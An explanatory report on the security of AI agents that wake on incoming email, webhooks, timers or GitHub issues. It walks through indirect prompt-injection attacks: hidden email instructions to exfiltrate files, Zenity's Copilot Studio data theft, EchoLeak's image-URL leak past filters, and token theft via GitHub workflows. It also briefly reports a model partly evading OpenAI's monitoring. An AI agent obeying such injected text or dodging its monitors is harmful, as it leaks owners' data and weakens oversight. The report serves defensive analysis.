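# Waking AI agents on incoming messages with no human present: risks, gates and approvals

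## What is the difference between waking an agent and asking it to read?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose actions and then carries them out. Agents answer email, book meetings, edit files and write software. In the most familiar arrangement, a person types a request, the agent works, and the person reads the result. Many agents can also start without a request, when an email arrives, a colleague mentions the agent in a chat channel, another program sends an automatic notification over the web (a webhook), or a timer runs out. The agent may then work at night, with access to its owner's accounts and files. In this report, the owner is the person whose account, machine or data the agent uses.

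### How an agent works

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an ordinary program with a defined set of arguments, for example one that sends an email, searches the web or runs a command on the owner's machine. The model can only produce text. To use a tool, it writes the tool's name and arguments in an agreed format. The software around the model, known as the runtime, recognises this text as a tool call, runs the tool and appends the result to the model's input. The model then reads the whole input again and writes the next step. This repeats until the task is complete or the run reaches a step limit.

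Everything a model takes into account at a given step is in its context window, the text it receives as input. For an agent, that text includes the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier conversation, notes from long-term memory, tool descriptions, and the results of tool calls so far. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, sort these inputs by trust. Developer and user prompts generally count as trusted, and anything a tool brings back from outside counts as untrusted, but only textual markers separate the two within the context. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

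### Why a model can take an email for an order

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. David C compares language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly built sites executed them. Parameterised queries solved this by passing the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next, and a stranger's sentence enters that sequence in the same form as the owner's.

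Indirect prompt injection exploits this. Somebody with no access to the agent places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model.) The agent becomes a kind of confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure them of prompt injection.

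Developers label text by its source. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why these labels work so poorly. They wrapped identical passages of neutral text in different role tags, such as user, tool output and the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested it on text written in the style of one role but tagged as another, and it mostly picked the role that matched the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

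Many injected commands still fail. In one of the same paper's experiments, a plain injected command succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts against every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist such commands because they have memorised common attack patterns, not because they recognise where the text came from. If so, the resistance will not carry over to unfamiliar wording. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction in a text from the success of the attack; an agent can read a poisoned email and carry on with its task.

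### One email, four routes into the agent

Suppose the owner of a small furniture workshop uses an agent that can read her mailbox and the company's shared files and can send email in her name. One night a message arrives from her timber supplier with a revised price list. The address is genuine, but an attacker has broken into the supplier's mail account and added a passage that her mail program does not display. The passage instructs any AI agent that processes the message to collect confidential files and send them to an outside address. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) calls such a sender "untrusted-but-admitted", meaning that the owner has opened the channel without personally trusting everyone who can write to it.

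The email can reach the model in four ways.

| How the email reaches the agent | Who chose the moment | Whose request the agent is serving | Who sees the output | Who can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for a summary of it | The owner | The owner's, about this email | The owner, at once | The owner |
| The owner asks something else and the system retrieves it | The owner chose when to ask; the search software chose the email | The owner's, about another matter | The owner, perhaps unaware that the email played a part | The owner, if something looks odd |
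| A heartbeat finds it | A timer | The owner's, from an instruction written earlier | Often nobody, unless the agent raises an alert | The owner, if she happens to be watching |
| Its arrival starts a run | The sender | The owner's, from an instruction written earlier, applied to whatever the sender wrote | Whoever reads the reply or the log | The owner, if she happens to be watching |

The summary is a case of on-request reading, in which the agent reads content because its owner has just asked it to, and she sees the result. The agent calls its mail tool, receives the text as a tool result, and shows her a summary. She knows which message the agent has read and roughly what a summary of a price list looks like, so a remark about sending files elsewhere would stand out. But as Pirch and colleagues point out, the channel and settings determine which parts of the transcript a user sees. A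 tool call may also finish before she has read anything. On-request reading therefore gives her only a chance to notice a problem and interrupt.

Retrieval makes the chance smaller. Suppose she never asks about the supplier's message, but a week later asks the agent what oak is likely to cost next year. Many assistants answer such questions by retrieval-augmented generation, in which search software picks out passages from mail and documents that seem relevant and adds them to the context window before the model answers. The price list mentions oak, so the search finds it, along with its hidden passage. She chose to ask the question but not to have the model read this email, and she may never learn that it did. But she is at her desk waiting for the answer, and she can stop if it is strange.

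A heartbeat is a timer that periodically starts an agent so that it can check its inbox, feeds and tasks. The best-known example is in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page on 12 October 2026, the agent takes a turn every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some login methods), stays silent if nothing needs attention, and sends alerts to the owner's direct messages. The default heartbeat described there does not review the inbox, so an owner who wants regular inbox reviews sets up a separate scheduled job.

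Suppose the workshop's owner set this up in the spring, with a line asking the agent to check new supplier mail and flag anything urgent. That line is a standing instruction, text written in advance that tells a woken agent what to do with whatever has arrived. At two in the morning the timer fires and the agent reads the supplier's email. If it concludes that nothing is urgent, the owner sees nothing. The agent is acting on her request, but she wrote that request months ago, without knowing about this email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between conversations, describes a trigger as a commitment to act when a condition holds. It warns that the authority behind a trigger can lapse, so an action the owner authorised last week may no longer be permitted today.

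An agent wakes when an event, rather than a request from its owner, starts a run. A timer tick counts as an event, but an email then has to wait for the next tick instead of starting a run on arrival. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* (25 May 2026 version) describes how event triggers work in Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents. When an event occurs, a connector sends the agent a payload with the event's details. The agent then follows its author's general instructions and any the author has attached to the payload. The trigger acts with the credentials of the person who built the agent, and an activity page shows a step-by-step record.

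In the workshop, the email starts the agent's run when it arrives at 2:07, so the sender has chosen when the agent acts. The agent follows a standing instruction to enter new prices in a spreadsheet and confirm receipt. The owner can read the record in the morning if she remembers to check. If the agent confirms receipt, whoever controls the supplier's mailbox will be the first person to see any of its output.

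Waking an agent also changes where the email sits in the context window. In the summary and the heartbeat, a tool fetches the email during another task. When the email's arrival wakes the agent, the email often becomes the task itself. Pirch and colleagues model an agent as a loop that waits for an event, such as a message, a webhook call or a timer, and then uses that event as the user prompt. On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's *Autonomous responses*, a guide for developers on its cloud platform, contained working code of this kind. Its sample for an email-triggered agent copies the sender, subject and body into a message with the role "user", which normally marks the words of the person in charge, so the supplier's text is labelled as the owner's. It is hard to judge how much harm this does, because the evidence from Ye and colleagues suggests that a correct label would have been weak protection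 anyway. Not all products do this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, presents an outside message to the model inside a tag that names the channel it came through.

A message can also be delivered without waking the agent. Cloudflare offers one function that stores a message and starts the model, and another that stores the message but leaves the model idle until its next turn. With the second, the supplier's email could enter the agent's conversation at two in the morning and have no effect until the owner asked for something.

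Runs that start on a message are by now an ordinary product feature:

- Microsoft has a beginners' course, *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, in which learners build a trigger that fires when new email reaches a monitored Outlook inbox, one of the event triggers that its documentation of May 2026 covers.
- ChatGPT workspace agents, which companies build for repeated tasks, could respond to every message in a Slack channel according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* as of 22 November 2026.
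- Claude Code could receive chat messages and webhooks in an open session while the user was away from the terminal, provided that the sender was on an approved list, as Anthropic documented the feature, then a research preview, on 3 November 2026.

### Zero-click and unattended

Security writers often call attacks on agents "zero-click", meaning that the victim does nothing to help the attack, such as opening an attachment, following a link or approving an action. A person can still be present during such an attack, whereas a run is unattended only when no person is watching or able to answer a question at once. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft repaired in May 2025, allowed a zero-click attack while a person was present. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attacker's email took effect when the user later asked Copilot a question, and the system retrieved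 the message and gave the user an answer. The question about oak in the workshop example is the same kind of case.

A run can be unattended even if the owner started it. She might ask the agent to work through three hundred supplier messages and then go to lunch, so nobody is watching when it reaches the bad one. An incoming email can also wake the agent while she has its log open and can see what it does. Heartbeat runs tend to start without the owner and run with nobody watching. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) calls them a "zero-click-like" attack surface and adds that users may never inspect the transcript afterwards.

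The two properties call for different defences. A designer can counter a zero-click attack by putting the click back, for instance by making the user confirm before her program loads anything from an outside address. An unattended run has nobody to confirm, so a defence must either work without a person or hold the run until one returns. David C recommends a rule that works without a person, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. In the workshop, this rule would stop the agent from opening the shared files or sending mail in the owner's name while it handled the supplier's message. It would also stop the agent from entering the new prices, which was the reason for waking it.

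## What does an attacker gain when no person is present?

The attacker who controls the supplier's mailbox can write while the workshop's owner is asleep, or on holiday if an out-of-office reply has given him the dates, and he can write again the next night. If the agent reads email only on request, his message has no effect until the owner asks about it, and he can't make her ask again. An agent that wakes on every message from an admitted sender will read as many messages as he sends.

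### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a single message has a probability p of making the agent follow its hidden instructions. It then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attacker sends n messages and each outcome is independent of the others, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the attacker has a 1% chance of success each time an agent reads his message (p), a hundred readings (n) give him a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. His chance passes 50% at the 69th reading. The same calculation applies if he sends one message to each of a hundred workshops and is willing to rob any of them. Capping the number of runs that one sender can start lowers n, and using a more resistant model lowers p.

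Real attempts are not independent, though, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low, depending on how much the attacker changes between attempts. Suppose the 1% average arises because one wording in a hundred always works on this agent and the other ninety-nine never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it a hundred times still has a 1% chance of success, but if he sends each wording once, he is certain to succeed.

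Some published tests of Anthropic's Claude models give success rates for both one attempt and many, which allows a rough check of the formula. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a VentureBeat report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model), and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan, named in several rows, is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

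| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts, measured | Many attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
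| Opus 5, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every measured figure is lower than the formula's, as expected if some test scenarios are much easier to break than others. Attackers would break the easy ones early and gain little from further attempts on the hard ones. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives 78.6% after about eight attempts, but the attackers needed 200 to reach that rate.

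An adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr automated this process in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). One language model wrote an injection, the target agent ran with it, and a second model scored from 1 to 10 how far the agent had complied. The first model then revised the text, and the program kept the most promising versions. They tested this on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, in simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Against GPT-5, injections tailored to one task succeeded in 4.5% of runs, and injections meant to work across many tasks succeeded in 4.7%. Over four rounds of optimisation, the general injections succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations and the tailored ones on only about 14%, a difference the per-run rates don't show.

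The attacking program in these experiments saw the agent's full response and its tool calls. A stranger who sends email sees less, perhaps only a confirmation of receipt. He can practise on a copy, but it has to closely match the original. Hofer and colleagues also used a different method to optimise injections on a small open model, and fewer than 2% of these worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general injections against GPT-5 failed completely on travel tasks, which the attacker had not practised on. The ones that did work on GPT-5 tended to fit in with the user's task instead of trying to override it. An attacker can more easily prepare for an agent that does the same job on every supplier email, because he can guess the task.

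### How often injections succeed against current models

Injection success rates have fallen quickly during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect injections from the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 0.21% of attempts against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol. Astra's 8.5% should not be ranked against the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, because the two companies evidently used different attacks or settings. Anthropic reported 20.0% for Sol on its own run of a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with OpenAI's 27.0%.

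Results also depend heavily on where the agent works. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts in a graphical interface, but in none of 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat later reported that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. That is well above the 0.5% for the same model in the table, though the tests differ in more than the attacker's ability to adapt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios in which Opus 5 controlled a web browser. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that figures like these count successful attempts in a test environment and do not give the probability of a breach in real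 use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. Anthropic also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The company has since released newer models, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

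OpenAI's tests of "dots" come closest to the workshop's situation. Dots are always-on agents that the company introduced on 29 September 2026. They use GPT-6 Astra, have their own cloud computer, and follow up on work across email, text messages and Slack. In each of 100 runs of one test, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks that GPT-Red had written with realistic sender names. OpenAI counted no successes among the 16,600 attack emails. In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email, using the dot's replies and tool calls as feedback. It never succeeded in 100 such chains, which included 2,638 valid attempts.

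These are strong results for an agent that handles mail on its own, and they are evidence against assuming that a patient sender must eventually succeed. But they don't rule out a low success rate. If 3% of such chains succeeded in the long run, a set of 100 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. The attacks in both tests also came from one program, and human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and sought confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask its user and reports that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. Exploiting the remaining known vulnerabilities typically takes considerable preparation and either advanced techniques or a highly permissive prompt, according to OpenAI, but owners who want an agent to work alone have a reason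 to write permissive prompts.

### No request to compare an action with

Several defences compare what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for, so they do not depend on the model noticing an attack. In CaMeL, one such design, a planner writes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. An email can then supply values for the plan, such as a price, but cannot add a step to it.

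*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks what caused each tool call. When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard reruns the step with the same history, but first rewrites the outside content to weaken anything that works as a command while keeping the facts. If the user's request prompted the call, the agent should propose much the same call again. If a hidden command prompted it, the call should change or disappear, and AttriGuard then blocks the original call. In the paper's tests, AttriGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set, with a small loss of useful work and about twice the usual number of tokens. CaMeL also stopped them all, but useful work fell by about 20% and it used five times the tokens. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could adapt to it succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5 to 82.0% against other defences that had done well on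 the fixed attacks.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places an auditor between the agent and its tools. The auditor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a bare record of earlier calls, and the agent's proposed call, but not the email itself. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If a check fails, the agent tries once more.

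CaMeL, AttriGuard and AgentVisor all depend on a request that the attacker did not write. If software labels the email that wakes the agent as the user's message, as Cloudflare's sample does, CaMeL would plan from the attacker's text. AttriGuard would weaken commands in tool results but leave the email unchanged, so the malicious call would still appear in the second run. AgentVisor's auditor would now see the attacker's words and find the attacker's address among the details the user had supposedly specified. Only its check of the tool against the developer's instructions would still have a trustworthy basis.

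A developer can fix this by treating the standing instruction as the request and the email as outside content. The amount of protection depends on what the standing instruction permits.

The workshop's instruction, with its details filled in, is to enter this supplier's new prices in the price column and then confirm receipt to the address on file. A planner can write every step before any email arrives, and sending confidential files to a stranger is not one of them. The instruction gives no support for that action either, so it should disappear when AttriGuard weakens the email's commands. One experiment by Ying and colleagues gives some support for fixing the task in this way. The attacker wrote the user's message, while the developer's instructions limited the assistant to one of seven language tasks. Handwritten attacks succeeded in 83 to 97% of cases without a defence and in none with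 AgentVisor. However, language exercises are very different from handling an office mailbox, and Ying and colleagues did not test injections optimised by a program.

Even when the agent's job is this narrow, an attacker can still falsify the price. The agent is told to copy whatever price the supplier sends, so the attacker can put a false one in the message without hiding a command there. He et al. describe attacks that misuse the values in a permitted tool call as generally harder to stop than attacks that need an extra tool. If the owner were present, she might notice that the price of oak had doubled overnight. When she is absent, the program needs a rule to catch such changes, such as holding back any change above a set percentage.

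A standing instruction such as "handle my inbox" covers an email that requests the drawings for a customer's table, but it gives the agent no way to tell a real customer from a thief. He et al. exclude this kind of case from the protection they claim for AttriGuard. In their example, a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit, so the attacker only has to add an item. A stricter comparison would not help much, because an inbox agent's legitimate work also comes from emails. If a customer asks for a copy of an invoice, the agent sends it because the customer asked. A defence that blocked every action that originated in an email would stop the agent from doing its job.

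A workable compromise is for the owner to write a standing instruction that lists the possible actions and lets the email's content determine which one the agent takes. He and colleagues give a similar example, an instruction to read a web page and write to Alice if the page is in English, otherwise to Bob. The page's language can determine whether Alice or Bob gets the message, but a message to Carol would still stand out.

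*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalizes this dependence on the task. It compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys outside text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn from it only what he could also have learned from the twin. In one example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who writes "send your calendar" gets it, but the agent still counts as secure because, under Alice's instruction, an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same calendar. If the agent also holds a password reset code, an injection that extracts the code is a real leak, since no meeting request could have produced it. The framework does not cover agents in which the model chooses every call, because they have no plan fixed in advance for a twin to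 follow. Agents that simply handle an inbox usually work this way.

### Late discovery

An owner who reads an odd summary can block the sender after the first failed attempt. At night no one is there to do this, so the attacker can keep trying. Suppose again that each email has a 1% chance of success, and that the owner notices one failed attempt in five and blocks the sender as soon as she does. The attacker's chance of success over a hundred emails then falls from about 63% to about 5%. If she notices only one failure in a hundred, it falls to about 44%. Even a fairly inattentive reader can therefore lower the risk substantially, assuming the attacker cannot continue from another address.

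A successful attack can also do damage for longer when no person is present. If the agent starts forwarding supplier contracts at 2:07 a.m. and the owner opens the log at 8 a.m., the forwarding has gone on for nearly six hours. If she never opens the log, it continues until somebody complains or money goes missing.

Software can do some of this noticing. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back the risky action and notified or asked the user. This involves a person again only if the user reads the notification. OpenAI also monitors dots for signs that they are acting against their users' wishes, and it pages its security team about the most serious findings. When OpenAI tested whether the model could evade this monitoring, the model had some success in avoiding the priority level that triggers a page.

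### Authority from an earlier day

A person who asks for a summary can give the agent access to only one message. A woken agent has whatever access its owner set up earlier, perhaps for several different jobs. In the workshop, the permissions to send confirmations and to read shared files are each fairly harmless alone, but the attacker's hidden passage exploits them together. Dongol's reset code is a similar case, because the agent had it for another task.

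OpenAI found signs that agents follow their permissions less reliably when they work for a long time. It gave dots a series of related tasks in one lasting environment and often changed their permissions without saying so directly. No run led to a severe breach. But with five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, it flagged 19.7%. In a separate test, dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases in which a permission changed explicitly during the work. Neither test involved an attacker, so the violations came from ordinary use.

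One remedy is to remove the agent's authority before it reads anything from a stranger. Dongol proves that an injection cannot leak more than the plan itself would if the controls permanently revoke every tool the injection could call by the time the agent first reads outside content. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one call. When a message starts the run, the agent reads outside content immediately, so it has to start without those tools. As with David C's rule on privileges, this prevents some useful work, so an agent that has lost the ability to send mail cannot confirm receipt.

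### When an unattended run can be safer

An owner's presence protects her only if she pays attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version of Claude Code that asked for permission before changing files or running most commands. Anthropic warned that constant clicking could lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve, but it did not report how often this happens.

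In a related test, OpenAI placed models in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy that told them when to get the user's approval. The policy lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised payments from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These results suggest that asking for approval helps a lot when a model often makes harmful mistakes, but little when it rarely does. The test covered mistakes rather than injections, and it did not measure what happens when the user approves requests out of habit.

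Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice reads a reply her agent drafted and approves the use of the email tool. Before the agent sends the reply, the model obeys an injected instruction and uses the approval to send private data instead. The controls then refuse to send the reply she read. If she approves the exact recipient and text, the injected instruction can't make the agent send anything else, although an attacker who can observe the timing may still learn whether the private data matches her reply.

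A narrow job with nobody present may carry less risk than a broad session with the owner at her desk. Dongol's simplest pair of agents illustrates this. Alice asks the first agent, which has her account number and can open web pages, to summarize an email. The email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the account number, and the agent leaks the number before Alice has read the summary. The second agent does the same work but loses the ability to open web pages as soon as it reads the email, so the attack fails whether or not Alice is there.

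Anthropic made a similar case for sandboxing, in which the operating system limits what an agent can reach. It argued that fixed limits can make an agent safer while reducing the number of permission prompts, and that an agent needs limits on both files and network connections. Without network limits, the agent can send out whatever it can read, and without file limits, it may find a way around the network limits. A sandbox would help the workshop's agent, but if it allows the agent to send email for its job, an injected command can send email too, unless something also restricts the recipients and contents.

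The argument for unattended runs depends on the job staying narrow. Removing the person from a broad session does not make it safer. An owner who first automates price lists may later add invoices, complaints and orders to the same agent, and each addition widens the range of actions that someone could plausibly request by email.

Neither Hofer and colleagues nor OpenAI isolated the effect of a person's presence, which would require sending identical messages to the same agent with the same permissions, once with a person watching and once without. OpenAI did run GPT-6 Astra both as a coding agent and as a dot on the same office tasks. It found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour, with a slightly lower overall rate for dots, at 0.84%. But the dots also had their own confirmation policy, which ranked higher among their instructions, and the comparison did not vary whether a person was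 watching.

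## What have attacks on agents started by messages shown?

Most published attacks on agents that wake on messages are demonstrations by researchers on a copy of a system or their own test accounts. The main exception, an attack on the coding tool Cline in early 2026, put unrequested software on the computers of people who installed an update. Several of the researchers behind the demonstrations work for companies that sell protection for AI agents, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger.

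### A customer-service agent that any email could start

Microsoft showcased a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how researchers at Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, made a simplified replica of it in early 2025 and attacked the replica by email.

Any email that reached the replica's mailbox started a run. The agent's job was to fill in missing details in customers' requests and forward them to the right representative. It had a file of account owners and a tool that fetched records from the customer database Salesforce, and it could send email.

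The attacker started without knowing any of this. He first got the agent to reply with the names of its files and tools. He then asked for one file by name and received all of it within seconds, about ten rows in the replica. Zenity estimates that the agent could have sent about a hundred rows at a time. Finally, he told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool, and it sent him dozens of customer records. One reply held only as many records as fit in an email, although Zenity describes this as the company's entire customer database. To copy a large database, he would have had to send more emails, each starting another run.

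The attacker also learned from the agent's replies how to continue. A stranger emailing an agent normally can't see its tool calls, but Zenity's attacker partly made up for this by getting the agent to describe itself. The workshop's agent would reveal much less if it could send only a fixed confirmation to the address on file.

A company might not notice a real attack of this kind. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, a commentary from July 2025, points out that administrators can search records of an agent's interactions but may not know what to look for. A message containing stolen customer data would be one among a great many ordinary messages.

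Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. The original attack emails stopped working. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix relied mainly on a classifier, a program that filters out likely injections before the agent reads them. Zenity doubts that this is enough, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways and languages. Zenity stands to benefit from such doubts, but Office 365 for IT Pros, whose author admits to an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, also expects attackers to find new wordings.

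Zenity advised developers to specify exactly which addresses can start an agent. Such a sender allowlist would have blocked the attacker in this demonstration, but not someone who had broken into the timber supplier's account.

A second flaw in Copilot Studio somewhat supports the doubts. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how an attacker could enter instructions in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and have customer data sent to his own email address. He did not need to log in, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the public record of the flaw. Capsule Security, which found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Claw Times (2026), drawing on VentureBeat, reports that data could still leak after the patch. The attack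 shows that the earlier fix left other routes open, but because it came through a form, it doesn't show that anyone reworded Zenity's emails to get past the classifier.

Capsule also found that instructions in a public sales enquiry form could make an agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform email out customer data. Salesforce responded by requiring human confirmation by default when an agent acts by email. This protects better than a classifier if somebody is there to confirm, but it removes much of the automation.

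### EchoLeak, where the attacker had to wait

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the attack that Reddy and Gujral analyse, by contrast, nothing happened until an employee asked Copilot a question that brought up the attacker's email.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, gives a different impression. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, which found the flaw, told Goldman that Copilot scans a user's email in the background, reads the message and follows its instructions. The two accounts are compatible if the background scan only makes the email available for later searches. In describing the attack, Reddy and Gujral explicitly assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

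Copilot could read any email or file the employee could open, but it could not send email. The attacker's hidden instructions instead made Copilot include an image in its answer, with confidential details in the image's web address. The chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. To make this work, Aim had to get past a classifier for injections, a filter that removed outside links, and a browser rule that blocked images from unknown sites.

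Aim reported a working demonstration to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and then repaired the service on its own servers. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected customers, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack. Gruss thought five months was a long time for such a repair. Aim, too, had a commercial interest, because it was offering clients interim protection for other agents.

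Zenity's attacker got his answer within seconds of sending an email. An attacker using EchoLeak could be much less certain of the timing, because he had to wait until the employee asked Copilot something that brought up his email. Suppose she asks five questions every working day, and the search retrieves the email for one question in fifty. He then waits ten working days on average, and has about a one-in-eight chance of still waiting after a month. If she never asks a relevant question, he gets nothing. He could raise his chances by mentioning many subjects in the email or by writing to many employees.

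The Copilot attacker also learned less from a failed attempt. If no request reached his server, he could not tell whether the search had missed the email, Copilot had ignored the instructions, or a filter had removed the image. And because the leak depended on the user's question, he had less control over what he stole than Zenity's attacker, who could name the file he wanted.

The employee's presence delayed the attack but did little to expose it. The email told Copilot not to mention the message in its answer, and Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image. The chat window had already sent the data by the time she could have become suspicious.

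### Coding agents that wake on public issues

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, usually a bug report or a request. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start a job, called a workflow, whenever someone opens an issue. Some maintainers use AI agents in these workflows to sort and answer issues, so a stranger can wake an agent by reporting a bug.

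Daelman described the danger in *PromptPwnd*, written for Aikido, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Aikido's main example was Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. A new issue there started a Gemini agent, and the workflow copied the issue's title and text directly into the agent's prompt. The agent had a key for Google's models, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that let it change issues. Aikido tested the attack on a private copy with dummy credentials. The agent followed instructions in an issue and pasted the model key and the GitHub token into the issue's text, which anyone could have read on a public repository. The same method could have exposed the Google Cloud token. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. BeyondMachines published an advisory about the findings, also titled *PromptPwnd*, on 6 December 2025.

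Aikido also claims that the weakness affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it does not name them and says it has confirmed a way to attack only some of the workflows. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how common exploitable agents are.

By default, two of the tools that Aikido examined, the GitHub versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, run only when the person who triggers them has permission to change the repository. A developer can switch this check off. Daelman calls that extremely dangerous for Claude Code because, in Aikido's tests, an outsider who could start such a workflow could almost always steal a powerful GitHub token, even if the workflow left the issue out of the prompt and Claude fetched the text itself. Codex has a second safeguard, which a developer would also have to weaken.

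On 21 December 2025, about two weeks after the advisory, Cline's developers switched off the check that admitted only trusted contributors, because they wanted Claude to sort issues from the general public. According to Cline's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any new issue then started the agent, with the issue's title in its prompt.

Claude could run any command on a temporary machine, but its GitHub permissions were limited. It could read the code and edit issues, but not change the code or see the credentials that Cline used to publish releases. However, the machine shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with a separate workflow that published a test version every night and did have those credentials. An attacker who took over the machine could replace files in the cache, wait for the nightly workflow to load them, and then collect the credentials. Limiting the agent's permissions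 was not enough, because a workflow with more access loaded files that the agent could alter.

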